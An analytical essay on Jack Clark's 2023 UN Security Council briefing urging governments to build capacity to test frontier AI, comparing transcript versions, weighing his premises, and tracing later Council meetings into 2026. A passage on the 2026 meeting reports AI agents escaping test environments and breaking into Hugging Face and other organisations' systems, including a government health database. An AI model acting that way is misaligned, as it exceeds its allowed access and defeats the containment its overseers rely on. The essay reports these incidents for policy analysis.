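# Jack Clark's 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council on governments' capacity to test AI

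## The July 2023 meeting and the speech

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). One of the three people who briefed it was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He told the Council that governments cannot leave the development of AI solely to companies, and that any sensible regulation starts with the ability to test AI systems. He added that nobody had yet settled how to do that testing. The speech is good evidence of what one leading developer was asking of governments, but it is much weaker evidence that the request was sound, because Anthropic sells the kind of system the tests would cover.

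### The Council and Britain's reasons

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, every member state agrees to carry out the Council's decisions. At a briefing, though, UN officials or invited speakers make a presentation and the members then deliver statements, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) from Security Council Report, a New York organisation that follows the Council's work. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite people "whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information or other help, but they have no vote. Clark attended under this rule, and Security Council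 Report expected no outcome from the session in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023).

The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly, and the president usually adds a few events of its own choosing to the programme. Britain held the presidency in July 2023, and its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, announced the AI meeting as the centrepiece of the month, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023). The UK government's press release, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, tied the session to the AI safety summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak planned to host that autumn, and to a new Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million for work on advanced models. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the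 day before the meeting, also placed it within a wider British campaign that had begun with a white paper on regulation in March. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, who chaired the meeting, told members that AI would affect the Council's work because it could unsettle deterrence, spread disinformation faster and help states or armed groups seek weapons of mass destruction.

Britain circulated a concept note in advance to frame the discussion, attached to *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). The opportunities it lists include early warning of conflict, real-time monitoring of ceasefires, mine clearance, aid logistics and the policing of sanctions. The risks include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the military use of AI, deepfakes aimed at peacekeeping missions, and the hijacking of poorly secured systems. Three guiding questions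 follow. How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI? How can AI improve the UN's own peace and security work, and what precautions would that need? How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts worse?

The British note does not mention testing models. Its third question comes closest, but it is about monitoring conflict, and a government could answer it at length without considering what a particular AI system can do. Clark introduced that subject himself. He was also a fairly late choice. On 2 July, Security Council Report still expected the outside speakers to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July, the note named Clark and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

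### What Clark had asked for before

Clark came to AI policy from journalism. He had covered neural networks at Bloomberg and distributed systems at The Register, according to *Jack Clark*, a profile from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was a fellow. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and left to help found Anthropic. According to *About*, his website biography, he also sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, so he was advising a permanent member of the Council when he addressed it.

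Throughout the speech, Clark discussed what governments know about AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how people can misuse it, or how it fails. Gender Shades, a well-known early evaluation from 2018, found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published results for more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large demographic disparities. A frontier model is harder to test than a facial recognition system because it performs many tasks, including some its developer does not know about. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, for example, outside users discovered that it could do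 some basic programming.

Two years before the Council meeting, Clark drew on the face recognition case in a proposal he wrote with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems and their effects. Officials at the time mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which the two thought too ad hoc and too slow. They proposed that governments regularly measure deployed systems for bias and other harms, research progress through publications and standard tests, and the talent, data and computing power that different actors control. They suggested modest pilot projects, such as a public competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems.

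Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools, while universities and private contractors could do parts of the work. They said that doing the work in-house would produce results that fitted policymakers' needs, train public servants who understood the technology, and make the state less dependent on third parties. They also predicted that if governments declined, the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, surprised legislators would write hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests.

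The two limited their proposal in a footnote. Governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. That is enough to audit a product already on sale, but not for pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its developer releases it and therefore before it has ordinary customers.

A year later, Clark had shifted his position on this point. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), he told the US Senate's commerce committee that government should support testing both before and after deployment, specifically through NIST. The printed hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2022), confirms the date as 29 September 2022, a little under ten months before his speech to the Council. He wanted shared testbeds, datasets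 and evaluations, and public computing resources so that academics could study large models, which by his estimate cost millions to tens of millions of dollars to train. He presented these proposals to the senators largely as a way to keep America ahead, with safety as one benefit among several. He did not explain how NIST would get access to an unreleased model.

### The three briefings

Clark spoke to the Council by video. In the official transcript, UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he opens with his conclusion that governments must come together, develop state capacity (their own ability to act on AI) and make powerful AI a shared endeavour rather than one that a few competing firms dictate. He recalls that ten years earlier DeepMind had taught a system to play Space Invaders, and says the same techniques now beat military pilots in simulations and stabilise the plasma in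 fusion reactors. Companies will probably go on defining the technology, he says, because they have the computers, data and capital. He sees threats to peace in the possible misuse of AI systems, their unpredictability and the small number of actors developing them. He asks his listeners to think of AI as a kind of human labour, on sale at the speed of a computer, and to consider the political leverage this gives to whoever sells it. He argues that AI should be tested rigorously, as people in critical jobs are. Several governments already emphasise testing in their plans, he says, but there are no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, so companies know things about their systems that governments do not. He closes by saying that regulation without effective measurement will fail, and that good evaluations would let governments hold companies accountable and let companies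 earn the world's trust.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke before Clark and described a similar problem, "a huge skills gap around AI in Governments" at both the national and the global level. His remedy was more international than Clark's. He welcomed calls for a new UN body, possibly modelled on a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would administer agreed monitoring and governance mechanisms and gather expertise for all countries to use. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board to report by the end of the year. He also wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

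Yi Zeng, who followed Clark, cared most about that last subject and did not give testing comparable attention. He argued that current AI systems process information without understanding it, so nobody should trust them with life-and-death decisions or diplomacy. He called for human control of all AI-enabled weapons and asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts might reach agreement more easily than diplomats.

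### The posted text and the UN record

Clark later published his speech on his website as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*. In a preface, he wrote that the text differed from what he had said by about twenty words, with "no real changes of substance". That count is low if it covers every altered word, since his changes to the lines about fighter pilots and future systems alone account for about twenty. A few of the differences also affect the substance. They can be checked against a third version, Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, a machine-made transcript that contains obvious errors but has not been polished by an editor.

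| Point | Clark's posted text | UN record | Machine transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of testing | "the most useful thing" | "a useful thing" | "the useful things" |
| Public investment | it "would make sense" for governments to invest in better testing | plans rely on testing "so that" governments "can invest" | governments "should invest in this area" |
| Understanding of AI | "we do not fully understand" | "we do not understand" | "we do not understand" |
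| "Regulatory capture" | comma follows | no comma | comma follows |

UN verbatim records are not always word for word. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the version as delivered, Guterres (2023) says that innovation will never again move "as slow as it is moving today"; the record has "as slowly as today". The Council's rules let representatives of participating states request corrections but do not mention invited individuals such as Clark.

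The phrase "a useful thing" looks like an editor's. ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the meeting, quotes Clark from the words "are to work on developing ways to test". Of the three versions, only the machine transcript fits the plural verb, so he very probably said useful "things". It is less certain that he said "most" before "useful", because the reporter uses the word only outside the quotation marks. The UN's recording, which lasts two hours and nine minutes, would settle it, but its page, UN Web TV's *Artificial Intelligence*, has only a summary and no transcript. Until someone checks the audio, it is safe to quote "most useful" from Clark's text, but not as his spoken words.

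The official record is plainly the worst of the three versions on investment. In it, countries' policy plans rely on tests so that governments can invest, which is not a plausible reason to rely on them. In the machine transcript and his own text, Clark says that governments should invest. He almost certainly made this request aloud, and it was the most concrete one in the speech, but a reader who consulted only the official record could miss it. Both transcripts lack the word "fully", which appears in his text, so Clark seems to have told the Council something starker than he had written.

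The last difference is a comma, which listeners could not hear, so it is a matter of interpretation. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or its rules come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. As Clark punctuated the sentence, a failure to invest in evaluation risks capture, damage to global security, and a future in the hands of a few companies. Without the comma, capture becomes the cause of the other two. The Associated Press also printed it without the comma, while the UN's press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, left capture out. Clark's own punctuation is the better guide to what he meant. With it, he claims less, because he lists capture as a danger without having to show that it would cause the others.

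In its headline, the Associated Press paraphrased Clark as saying that big technology companies "can't be trusted" to guarantee safety. Neither that phrase nor the word "independent" appears in any version of the speech. Clark asks governments to develop state capacity and invest in evaluation, but he never says who should run the tests. His wording would allow for a government laboratory, outside testers on a public contract, or companies that examine their own models with government-funded methods. Two years earlier, he and Whittlestone had wanted governments to own the core of the work and had warned of measurement schemes that industry would fund for its own ends, a warning he did not repeat to the Council.

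## Clark's argument, premise by premise

Clark left open who should run the tests, and how much that matters depends on what the tests are for. He did not lay his argument out as a list, but the text that Clark posted supports this reconstruction:

1. Companies have the sophisticated computers, the data and the capital, so they will probably go on defining AI.
2. People can misuse AI systems, and even the developers cannot fully predict what the systems will do.
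3. AI resembles human labour that its makers can sell at the speed of a computer, so those makers gain political leverage.
4. Without agreed tests, companies keep an information advantage and governments struggle to hold them to account.
5. Regulation should therefore start with the ability to evaluate AI systems.

### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that companies have the resources. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with the power of technology companies, gave more detail than Clark when she addressed Britain's AI safety summit that November. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she pointed to Nvidia's near monopoly, the position of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, and the advantage that private datasets give large firms. Clark expects companies to go on defining AI because they hold these resources.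 But Kak objected to the "linearity and inevitability" of conversations about AI, and said regulators had let power concentrate by acting late. If she is right, governments could change the fact Clark starts from, that companies hold the resources, and he gives no reason to think they couldn't.

The premise about misuse and unpredictability is the best supported, but it also complicates the conclusion. Clark's example of misuse is biology, where a system that helps scientists may also help someone build a weapon. On unpredictability, he compares developers to people who build engines without understanding the science of combustion. Users find capabilities that the developer did not expect, and a system can show "subtle problems" after release that nobody saw in the laboratory. People ran steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, so engineers can test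 a machine they do not understand, but they learn only how it behaves under the conditions they tried. If Clark is right about what laboratories miss, governments need to keep testing systems after release and have some way to withdraw one that goes wrong. He touches on continued testing when he mentions the on-the-job assessment of human workers, but he does not discuss withdrawal.

Clark introduces the comparison with labour to dramatise the issue. He says that anyone with enough money and data can now create an "artificial expert" in a given field, and asks who should have access to such experts, who should be able to make and sell them, and which kinds a society should allow. The comparison also supports his argument, because whoever sells a substitute for human work gains influence as more of the economy depends on it. That seems right, though it depends on the number of sellers. Ten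 companies offering equally good artificial accountants at close to cost would have little hold over a government, while one or two might have a great deal.

Clark then argues for testing by comparing AI systems with people in critical jobs. But exams test competence. If a single agency supplied most of a country's doctors, medical exams would make the doctors safer without reducing the agency's power over the hospitals. A person who fails an exam also doesn't get the job, whereas Clark proposes the exam without the power to reject a system that fails.

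Clark's account of the information advantage is also incomplete. He blames the lack of agreed tests, but access matters at least as much. A developer can study its unreleased models, training data and failed experiments, and an agreed test does not by itself let an official see any of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by outside assessors they select. That is overstated, because government bodies test some models, but a company that picks its own assessor keeps much of its advantage. Controlling what assessors publish also preserves that advantage. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can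 publish because they worried about trade secrets. If the report is correct, Anthropic has tried to keep part of the advantage that Clark, its co-founder, described to the Council as a problem.

### Four things the speech runs together

Clark treats four activities as if they were one. Public development would mean that governments build AI systems themselves, or pay for computers that people outside the companies can use to build them. Public testing means that a government examines systems others have built. Regulation sets binding rules. Accountability means that a developer has to answer for its conduct and face consequences if the answer is bad.

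A government can have any one of these without the others. A state laboratory could build its own model without ever examining a private one. A ministry could test every model on the market but have no rules to apply to the results, and a legislature could pass rules with no official able to check compliance. A court could hold a company liable for an accident in a country with no AI law or testing body.

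Clark opens by calling for shared development but ends by asking for better tests. Even if governments had perfect tests, a few companies would still decide what to build, when to build it and whom to sell it to.

A more charitable reading is that Clark wants to share control over the direction of AI and does not much mind who owns the laboratories. He objects to a small number of firms "dictating" development, and he closes with a hope for a balance of power between developers and citizens. A later interview supports this reading. The journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private firms should build AI for profit, given that Anthropic had compared it to nuclear weapons and the United States does not let private companies build those. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that turns out cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society's main question is how to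 govern such factories. He did not propose taking them out of private hands.

Even on the charitable reading, testing alone is not enough, because a government that can only observe does not share control. In the preface to his posted text, Clark wrote that many people in AI policy put safety ahead of the concentration of power, whereas he thinks the two are linked. He argued that someone could fully solve safety and still face so much social instability from concentrated power that the achievement "may not mean much". He acknowledged that some people would find this controversial. If he is right, this counts against his own remedy, because a good test of whether a model is dangerous helps with safety but does very little about who owns the model. The public computing resources he had requested in the Senate would have put some capacity outside the companies, but he did not repeat that request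 to the Council.

### What a government can do with a finding

Suppose a government laboratory tests an unreleased model and correctly finds that it gives much more help towards building a biological weapon than a person with some training could get from textbooks and a search engine.

If the government has no legal power over the model, officials can tell the developer what they found and ask for a delay or better safeguards. They can brief their own health and security agencies, warn the firms that sell synthetic DNA, stop buying the developer's products and ask the legislature for a law. They could also publish their findings, although the details might help an attacker and their access agreement might forbid it. Many of these steps would help. The developer may well cooperate, since no company wants to be linked to an epidemic. But it may also dispute the result, or fear that a rival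 will release something similar next week. It can then release the model even though officials know the danger. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked in a similar position. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Congress had not yet established the centre in law.

A regulator with legal power can do much more with the same finding. It can forbid release until the developer adds safeguards and the model passes a second test, or limit access to vetted biologists. It can require the same test of every competitor, so that a company that cooperates does not lose the market to one that refuses. The regulator must also ensure that somebody decides in advance how much help counts as too much, and that the developer has a way to appeal. Even a strong regulator can do less once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers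 that make up the trained system), because anyone can keep a copy and no order will recall them all.

Governments can also use their power without stating a finding, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Tests may have informed the order, but its stated grounds gave the company and the public little to check. Clark's insistence on measurement looks stronger in this case, because a published finding restrains the regulator as well as the company.

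### Whether testing should come first

Kak in effect argued for structural remedies, with governments contesting concentrated power directly. She cited steps that need no model evaluation: President Biden's executive order had told the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules for fair competition in AI, and the White House budget office had brought competition into federal purchasing. A defender of Clark could reply that breaking up a cloud company would not reveal whether any model helps with bioweapons, and that a market with more developers has more models to check. Both points are fair, and Kak would probably accept them, because she is not against testing. She welcomed the momentum towards independent tests before release, called the companies' voluntary commitments "fragile" until lawmakers put them into national rules, and said evaluators need access, resources and legal protection.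 She also wanted "real enforceable consequences" for the harms they find. Her objection succeeds against testing as an answer to concentrated power, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing as an answer to misuse.

Another objection is that governments can make rules and courts can assign liability before good measurement exists. A court hearing a claim for damages has to establish that someone suffered harm and who caused it, and it can do this without an agreed benchmark. Legislators can likewise require companies to secure their models against theft or to report accidents. Clark's claim that "any sensible approach" will start with evaluation would rule out these measures as a first step.

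The best reply comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so early laws ran a high risk of imposing pointless paperwork while missing the most serious threats. He cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He also offers some evidence from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, saying that with a fixed list of requirements, items that barely matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list.

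That is one company's account of its own paperwork, and the conclusion suits a company that preferred lighter rules at the time. It is still a plausible argument against detailed technical requirements. It does not apply to liability, which does not require a list of dangers in advance. It also does not justify Clark's wording, because Amodei says Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that aimed first at transparency. Under these laws, developers disclose their safety procedures and whatever tests they already run, and report serious incidents. Regulation came first and was supposed to produce the evidence for later, more precise rules. Evaluation matters a great deal for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, but it is not the only sensible starting point for regulation.

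Anthropic has since largely accepted the objection that measurement is weak without the power to act on it. Amodei now says it is time to go beyond transparency, and cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, as his model. Under his proposal, developers that train models above a threshold of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter a release based on the results, but only for those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. This is close to the bioweapon case with legal power added, and it goes well beyond anything Clark asked of the Council.

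Clark's own position has also changed. In 2023 he did not propose slowing AI down. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later he and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published a post on the subject, calling for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow down together, according to Quartz (2026). Scientific American quotes the post as asking for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and safety research can catch up. Such an option would depend on measurements that let each party verify that the others had slowed, and even more on authority that no testing laboratory has.

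It is less clear how far Anthropic supports a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that developers should now improve capabilities more slowly. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which would reduce the information advantage more than a standard test could. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If pausing is infeasible, it is hard to see how the world can have an option to pause, although Clark and Favaro may have meant that governments should work to make it feasible.

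### Regulatory capture from both directions

Clark did not explain how a lack of testing would lead to regulatory capture, but the mechanism is easy to infer. Officials who cannot measure a system themselves have to ask its developer what it can do, which dangers matter and what level of risk is normal, and their rules will then reflect the developer's answers. The argument is sound if the people who run the tests are independent, an assumption that critics have challenged.

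Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the evaluators are themselves captured by the industry they test. He describes members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, as tied to the industry through wealthy donors and staff who move between the two. He also argues that the forum's independence standard has gaps and cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited to test its next model. Government testers face pressure from within government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing centre, by then renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

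The opposite accusation is that rules urged by leading AI firms are themselves a form of regulatory capture. The Associated Press report on Clark's speech, carried by ClickOrlando, already cited unnamed sceptics who said regulation could favour rich first movers because smaller firms would struggle with the cost of complying. If required tests cost $5 million per model, for example, they would take up 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 50 per cent of a $10 million one. The objection applies poorly to Clark's 2023 request, since he asked governments to spend money and proposed no duties on companies. It applies better to Amodei's mandatory tests. His computing threshold would exempt small developers, but a firm trying to grow into a rival of Anthropic would have to pay for the tests once it crossed that threshold.

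David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, the day after Clark published an essay based on a speech. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes the essay's most famous line, that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark also described current systems as increasingly self-aware and beginning to help design their successors, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025), and admitted to being "a little frightened". In a preamble in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) said that his argument did not depend on whether AI is truly sentient. He was worried because signs of situational awareness point to something complex inside the systems that nobody can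 fully explain or predict. He had made the same point in less alarming language in the 2023 briefing, when he compared AI development to building engines without a science of combustion.

Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was closely aligned with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

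Sacks's post fails as an answer to Clark's essay. The essay's remedy, as 404 Media summarises it, was that companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns, which would hardly be a barrier to start-ups. The post is partly right about Anthropic's lobbying, since Amodei says the company helped to pass state laws. But "principally responsible" is a much larger claim, and Sacks offered no evidence for it in the post. He also had his own interests, as an investor and as an official of an administration hostile to such laws. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for those who want AI to go faster.

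By September 2026 the suspicion had spread well beyond the White House. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent tests before release, experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said the largest companies gain a business advantage even without regulation by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he says in Hürriyet Daily News'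 *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026).

Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Clark's 2022 testimony and 2023 speech bear this out, but those calls could also have been part of a long-term commercial strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is sincere. Karpf points out that even if Amodei is, Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so the question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

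The details of a proposal are better evidence on that question than anyone's motives. A law that let the government block Anthropic's own models would be a real burden on the company, which is evidence against reading Amodei's plan as simple capture. But he would let either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects do the testing, and he does not say in his essay who would choose or pay the private testers. If the developers did, officials would again depend on companies for what they know about AI, which is the danger Clark described to the Council.

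## How the Security Council responded, in 2023 and in 2026

All fifteen Council members spoke after the 2023 briefings, and several accepted Clark's premise that nobody fully understands these systems. Albania's ambassador said that even the scientists who design AI models often don't fully understand how the models arrive at their outputs. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister spoke of models whose capabilities exceed their creators' understanding and control. But most of the discussion was about peacekeeping, disinformation and autonomous weapons. The Council's record shows no member proposing that governments test frontier models.

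### The replies in 2023

Russia, which spoke last, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said Britain's concept note offered no concrete argument for a link between AI and international security, and that experts in specialised forums would probably need years to work out the risks. He had asked a chatbot whether AI threatens peace, and he read out its answer, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. He nevertheless told the Council that the supposed link was "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him.

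Brazil had a better objection. Its ambassador argued that companies develop AI mostly for civilian purposes and that its largest effects will probably come from peaceful uses. He thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter, and preferred to hold a long-term discussion in the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Ghana also said that drawing up principles should not be left to the Council, because the wider membership has an equal stake. Malta and Switzerland saw a role for the Council in monitoring developments and dealing with threats as they arise, though Switzerland wanted it to follow the Assembly on the legal framework. Neither country connected this role to Clark's proposal, although a council that monitors AI needs someone who can measure what AI systems do.

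Russia's position on who should govern AI was close to Clark's. Its representative, Polyanskiy, said that the private sector had always developed digital technologies while governments lagged behind in regulating them, and that states should now take the lead. But he opposed any supranational oversight body, and his example from Russia was a code of ethics that technology companies wrote and that creates no legal obligations. China wanted the UN to coordinate while each country built a system suited to its own conditions. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, also accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to obstruct other countries' technological progress.

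The United States mostly described what it was already doing, including President Biden's meeting with leading AI companies that May and NIST's voluntary guidelines for managing risk. The United Arab Emirates said governments could not keep up with AI. It wanted common rules "before it is too late", but warned that overregulation would hamper innovation, particularly in emerging countries. Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework. Mozambique was prepared to negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, but did not say who would gather that evidence.

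China came closest to taking up testing. Zhang called for stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle of AI", and went further than Clark by asking that humans be able to press a pause button at critical moments. But Zhang spoke of AI in general and did not say whether governments, companies or a UN body should do the evaluating. Russia wanted developers to assess the risks regularly themselves, which would leave their information advantage intact. Switzerland's ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, credited Clark with making clear the need for a common framework shared by governments, businesses, civil society and researchers. That was a generous reading of his call for a shared endeavour, and she did not mention the tests. Even Cleverly, whose government had just funded a taskforce on advanced models, did not mention testing in his national statement.

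This silence is weak evidence that governments rejected the idea, because delegations usually bring prepared statements and the British note had not asked about testing. Still, the meeting closed at 12.15 p.m. without a resolution, statement or other agreed text, and no member took up Yi Zeng's suggestion of a working group either.

The Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando covers the three briefers and Cleverly but none of the other fourteen members, so its readers could not tell that Clark's request went unanswered. The words "can't be trusted" in its headline, which were not Clark's, also shift his argument towards dishonest companies, although tests can catch developers' honest mistakes as well as their lies. The body of the article is fairer and quotes him at length on evaluation.

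The Council held its second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, at the request of the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired it, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a debate that opened with briefings from Guterres and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. By then Britain had a body for testing AI, the UK AI Security Institute. In its statement, published as the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Britain said the institute had more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world.

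### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the next meeting during the General Assembly's busiest week. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

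Russia's earlier complaint that AI's link to security was hypothetical had also become harder to defend. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

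The break-ins from test environments complicate Clark's case for testing. In 2023 he presented testing as a safeguard, but in these incidents companies that were testing for dangerous behaviour let it spread outside the test environment. This is hardly a reason to stop testing, since a model that breaks out of a test could do at least as much damage after release. But a government that wants to test frontier models needs a secure place to do it.

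Four people briefed the Council. Bengio spoke as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly had created the year before, so the Assembly by then had some of the role that Brazil wanted for it. He told members that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would give regulators a power to refuse that testing alone does not.

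Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. He also made a point that Clark had made three years earlier: "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

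Amodei's requests were the closest to Clark's, and more specific. He wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that other states were keeping their commitments. He also wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying others of serious incidents, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clark had wanted governments to know what companies were building, and Amodei's main addition was that governments should also be able to check on one another.

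Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, emphasized disclosure more than tests. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others could learn from an attack like the one on his company. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he recommended open-source tools to counter it. He also warned against basing policy on fear and science-fiction imagery. His business depends on open-source AI, just as Altman and Amodei sell closed models, so each executive proposed a remedy compatible with his company's business. Yet Delangue's proposal would reduce the information advantage in a way that tests alone do not, because a trace records what a system did in a real incident, not only how it performed on the questions testers chose.

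The governments disagreed more than the briefers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press the pause button, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report. In 2023, China had asked for humans to have a pause button. Its ambassador in 2026, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation and equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. Russia again wanted each state to decide its own controls.

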